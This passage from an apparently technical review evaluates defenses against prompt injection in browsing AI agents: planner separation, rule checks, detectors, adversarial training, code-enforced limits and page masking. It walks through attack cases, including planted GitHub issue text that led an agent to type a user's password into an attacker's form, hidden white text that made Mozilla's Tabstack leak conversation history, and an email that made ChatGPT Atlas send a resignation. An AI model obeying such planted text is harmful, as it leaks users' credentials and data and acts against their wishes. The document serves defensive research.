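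Pr[*π* | *q*, *Q*₁] = Pr[*π* | *q*, *Q*₂]

An attacker can rewrite the untrusted text in any way without changing the probability of any plan. The guarantee covers the choice of steps but not their results. A planted sentence can still spoil a summary, because the model writing the summary has to read the untrusted text.

Mudryi and colleagues describe a looser version in which the planner may also see "sanitized" data. That would weaken the guarantee, which would then depend on how well the sanitizing worked.

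Strict separation is harder on the web than in a fixed workflow. In the email example, the planner has one tool for searching and another for sending, both defined in advance. A browsing agent's next step is usually to click a particular button, and it has to read the page to find the available buttons. If the monitor labels the whole page untrusted, the planner can't read the buttons, but if it labels the page trusted, the planner also reads whatever an attacker has written there.

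### Checking actions against rules

A formal rule check lets the model read the whole page and examines only the actions the model proposes. It compares each action, its details and a record of where the data came from against a developer's rules, then allows or blocks the action. One example in the paper is a rule against running code from an external address. Another stops an agent that has read a confidential spreadsheet from sending a Slack message with a link preview, which could leak the contents.

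The paper credits this approach to *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, by Mislav Balunović and colleagues. (Its reference list mistakenly gives that work the identifier of the f-secure paper.)

Mudryi and colleagues write that rule checks provide "strict guarantees", which is fair for actions the rules cover, because a hijacked model can't override checks written in ordinary code. But a rule can't block an action its author did not foresee, and it is only as reliable as the record of where data came from. Web pages make checking harder because the same action, a click, can open a menu or transfer money, and the checker has to work out from the page which it will do.

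### Which measures would have stopped the password theft?

The GitHub demonstration had five steps, and different measures could have broken each of them.

| Step in the theft | Measure that could break it | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| The planted text enters the prompt | Separation, or a detector that blocks the page | The planner can't choose links on unfamiliar pages; false alarms stop ordinary tasks |
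| The model adopts the planted task | Marking off text, paraphrasing, training and prompting | Small, though paraphrasing could alter text the user wants copied exactly |
| The agent opens the attacker's server | A rule limiting which sites it may visit | The agent can't follow useful links to other sites |
| The code types the real password | A rule tying each password to its own site | The developer has to list the sites for every password |
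| The agent submits the form | A rule requiring the user's approval | The user has to be available, and may approve without reading |

The fourth step is probably the best place to intervene. Few tasks require an agent to type a GitHub password on an unfamiliar site, so a rule against it would interfere with little legitimate work, and it works no matter how persuasive the planted text is. Browser Use later added an option of this kind, which restricts credentials to particular sites.

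Separation could also have worked in this case, because GitHub's layout is well known. A planner could set the steps in advance (open the repository, list the issues and copy each description), and another model could then read the descriptions. Planning ahead would be harder on an unfamiliar site, or for a request such as "fix the problem described in this issue", where the untrusted text determines what to do.

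Most of the damage-limiting measures would have helped less. The attack sent the password in a single form submission, so there was no long series of actions to slow down, and a session reset afterwards would have come too late. The user could at least have used logs to find out which password to change. Memory inspection would have found nothing, because the attack did not rely on stored memory.

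### The two borrowed results

"The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents" (Mudryi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detector cut attack success from about 25% to about 8% in AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools such as email, Slack and online banking. Both numbers appear in the introduction of the *AgentDojo* paper (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), but they are not a before-and-after comparison. Debenedetti and colleagues tested the detector on an agent running GPT-4o, against their strongest attack, which succeeded 57.7% of the time without a defense. The detector therefore reduced attack success by more than Mudryi and colleagues report.

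The paper also omits that the detector reduced how often the agent completed its tasks. The detector was a small text classifier that checked the result of every tool call and stopped the agent if it flagged anything. With it, the share of attacked cases in which the agent completed the user's task without harmful side effects fell from 50% to 21%. Some of that loss is inevitable, since even a correct alarm leaves the task unfinished, but Debenedetti and colleagues also found that the detector raised too many false alarms.

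A simpler form of isolation blocked attacks about as well and left the agent more useful. Before reading any untrusted data, the model chose the tools it needed and lost access to the rest. An agent asked to summarize emails could then read them but not send any. Attack success fell to 7.5%, and the agent completed 56% of tasks under attack. This would probably help a browsing agent much less, because almost every browsing task requires clicking, typing and navigation, and an attacker needs only those same actions. Even in AgentDojo, the tools for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack in 17% of cases.

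The other result the paper takes from earlier research is the f-secure design's 0% attack success rate. Wu and colleagues got this result with all four models they tried on InjecAgent, a set of simulated attacks on agents that use tools. The basic attacks succeeded against ordinary agents 17.4% to 51.6% of the time. However, the researchers labelled every simulated tool result as untrusted, so the planner never read an attack. The 0% rate confirms that the monitor worked, but the design made that rate almost certain.

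Mudryi and colleagues add that the design preserved normal functionality. Wu and colleagues tested this on separate tool-use tasks, where their system, running GPT-4 Turbo, got 95–100% of final results right, at least as many as an ordinary agent. They did not test whether the agent could do useful work while handling hostile data, except in three worked examples, including the budget emails.

*Context manipulation attacks* (June 2025) comes closest to showing how such defenses hold up in Browser Use. It describes a simple injection, placed on the text-sharing site Pastebin, that extracted private information from Browser Use and another agent, Agent-E. After the researchers added defensive prompts, the agents rejected most simple injections. The researchers did not consider this complete protection and went on to attack the agents' memory instead.

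### Detection and training since 2025

Detectors have improved considerably since AgentDojo. *BrowseSafe++*, from the AI search company Perplexity and university researchers, extends the earlier BrowseSafe benchmark from 14,719 pages to 38,675 pairs of pages. Each pair is a page with an injection and the same page without it, so a detector can't score well just by recognizing suspicious topics. Most of the injections came from live websites.

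The researchers used these pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector with 0.8 billion parameters. When it read the pages' HTML code, it classified 98.3% of them correctly and flagged 1.35% of the harmless ones. When it read two simplified text versions of the pages, it was about 93% accurate and flagged 5.8–7.4% of the harmless ones. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general-purpose model on most of these measures, was about 91% accurate but flagged 14–15% of harmless pages.

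Even small false-alarm rates add up over a long task. If errors on different pages were independent, an agent that opened 20 harmless pages would have a 24% chance of at least one false alarm with BrowseSafe-Guard reading HTML, and a 95% chance with GPT-6 Astra. Attackers who can keep revising their text can also defeat many detectors, so tests on fixed attacks show how detectors perform in the best case.

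A model can follow an injection even when it is able to recognize it as an attack. Across fifteen models, 74% of the injections that a model followed during a task were ones the same model had flagged in a separate detection test. This is a reason to run detection as a separate step that can block the page, instead of relying on the agent to act on what it can recognize.

Companies that make browsing agents combine detection with training. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes training Claude on simulated web pages with planted instructions and rewarding it for refusing them. Classifiers also scan untrusted content, and human testers look for new attacks. In tests that gave an automated attacker 100 attempts per environment, about 1% of attacks succeeded against the company's Chrome extension running Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since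 replaced. Anthropic considers 1% a meaningful risk. The rate appears to be the share of individual attempts that succeeded, so a persistent attacker's chance of success could be higher.

OpenAI has automated the paper's twelfth measure, repeated testing. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the company trained a model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacking model tries an injection in a simulator, reads a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection. In one attack the model found, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to their CEO when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

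OpenAI then trained the agent against such attacks, but it gives no success rates from before or after the training. The company considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advises users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when the task allows, and to check the agent's requests for confirmation carefully.

### Limits enforced in code

In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) argues that even a 1% failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to someone's bank, email and work accounts, and recommends specialized agents with limits set in code. A browsing agent made by a company Vardanyan founded completed about 85% of the 53 challenges in WebGames, a test of web skills on which humans score 95.7%. This suggests that a specialized agent with such limits can be capable, but WebGames does not measure resistance to attacks.

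Mozilla's fix for Tabstack, its web automation service, is an example of such limits in a product. On 13 May 2026, the browser company Brave reported that hidden white-on-white text on a web page could hijack the service. When asked only to summarize the page, the agent opened another site, pasted the user's conversation history into a form and submitted it. Mozilla deployed the fix on 1 June, and Brave verified it.

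Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* describes a check between the model's decisions and the browser. For each form, the check is based on the type of field, where the value came from and whether a person approved it. The agent may fill in search boxes and date pickers, but it needs permission to fill in free-text or sensitive fields. The agent may submit approved types of data only to the same host as the current page. Developers can exempt trusted sites when a task needs more freedom.

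These rules would probably have stopped the GitHub password theft when the agent typed into the attacker's form. The same-host rule alone would not have been enough, because a form on the attacker's site can submit to that same site. If the attacker disguised the field as a search box, the defense would depend on checking where the value came from.

Mozilla also puts tags around web content in the prompt and describes this boundary as structural, but the model still has to respect them.

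Tighter limits usually make an agent less useful. A University of Washington team examined seven browsers with built-in agents and found that four offered ways around the same-origin policy. The team demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT Atlas in which a website stole information from the site that had embedded it. The least risky browser, Firefox AI Mode, was also the most limited.

### Separation designs for web pages

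Several designs from 2026 try to make separation practical on the web by dividing up the page, so the planner can see the buttons without reading everything around them.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić et al., 2026) describes a defense that replaces untrusted parts of a page with placeholders such as "user comment" or "advertisement". The agent sees the layout and the site's own buttons, but not the hidden text. This would have stopped the GitHub attack, but masking alone would also have hidden the issues the user had asked the agent to read.

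*Secure-CUA* (2026) deals with this by letting the agent ask questions about masked content through a separate program that controls the answers. Its developers wrote the masking rules by hand for each application, which would be hard to do for the whole web. *Prismata* (Villa et al., 2026) avoids that work by using a page's structure to infer who wrote each part. It then hides or restricts untrusted content and limits the agent to actions that fit its task.

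Both approaches depend on correct labels. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) reports that a single mislabelled element raised attack success from 0% to 6% in tests of the masking design. Iqbal also objects that Prismata's labels rely on a language model's judgment, which separation was supposed to avoid.

Iqbal's own system, INTACT, shows the planner one page element at a time, along with the user's task and a log of earlier actions that omits text from other elements. The planner decides whether to click, type, select or do nothing. Ordinary code then checks that the element supports the action, so the agent can't click a plain paragraph, whatever text it contains. The code also requires the user's approval before the agent acts on anything a third party added to the page.

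Iqbal tested INTACT on 1,091 real web pages with planted attacks, using a model instructed to obey them. A conventional planner that read the whole page followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got through the planner, and each of those could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. Of the 1,091 harmless tasks, 979 would have needed no such request.

INTACT's protection slows planning, which took 83 seconds instead of 2.5 and an average of 55 model calls per task instead of one, although running calls in parallel could reduce the delay. INTACT also can't compare values in different elements, such as the prices of two flights. Iqbal reports that isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks. An AI judge rated 10% of INTACT's plans inappropriate, against 4.9% for the conventional planner, and could not decide on about a third of the plans from each.

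INTACT's results also don't cover an attack like the one on GitHub. The system trusts whatever a site's own servers deliver, and GitHub's servers deliver issues written by strangers. The planted paragraph could not have sent the agent to another site by itself, but a link in the issue would count as GitHub's own, and the agent could click it without asking. The attacker would control the whole page that the link opened, a situation Iqbal explicitly excludes. A rule restricting the password to GitHub would still apply on that page.
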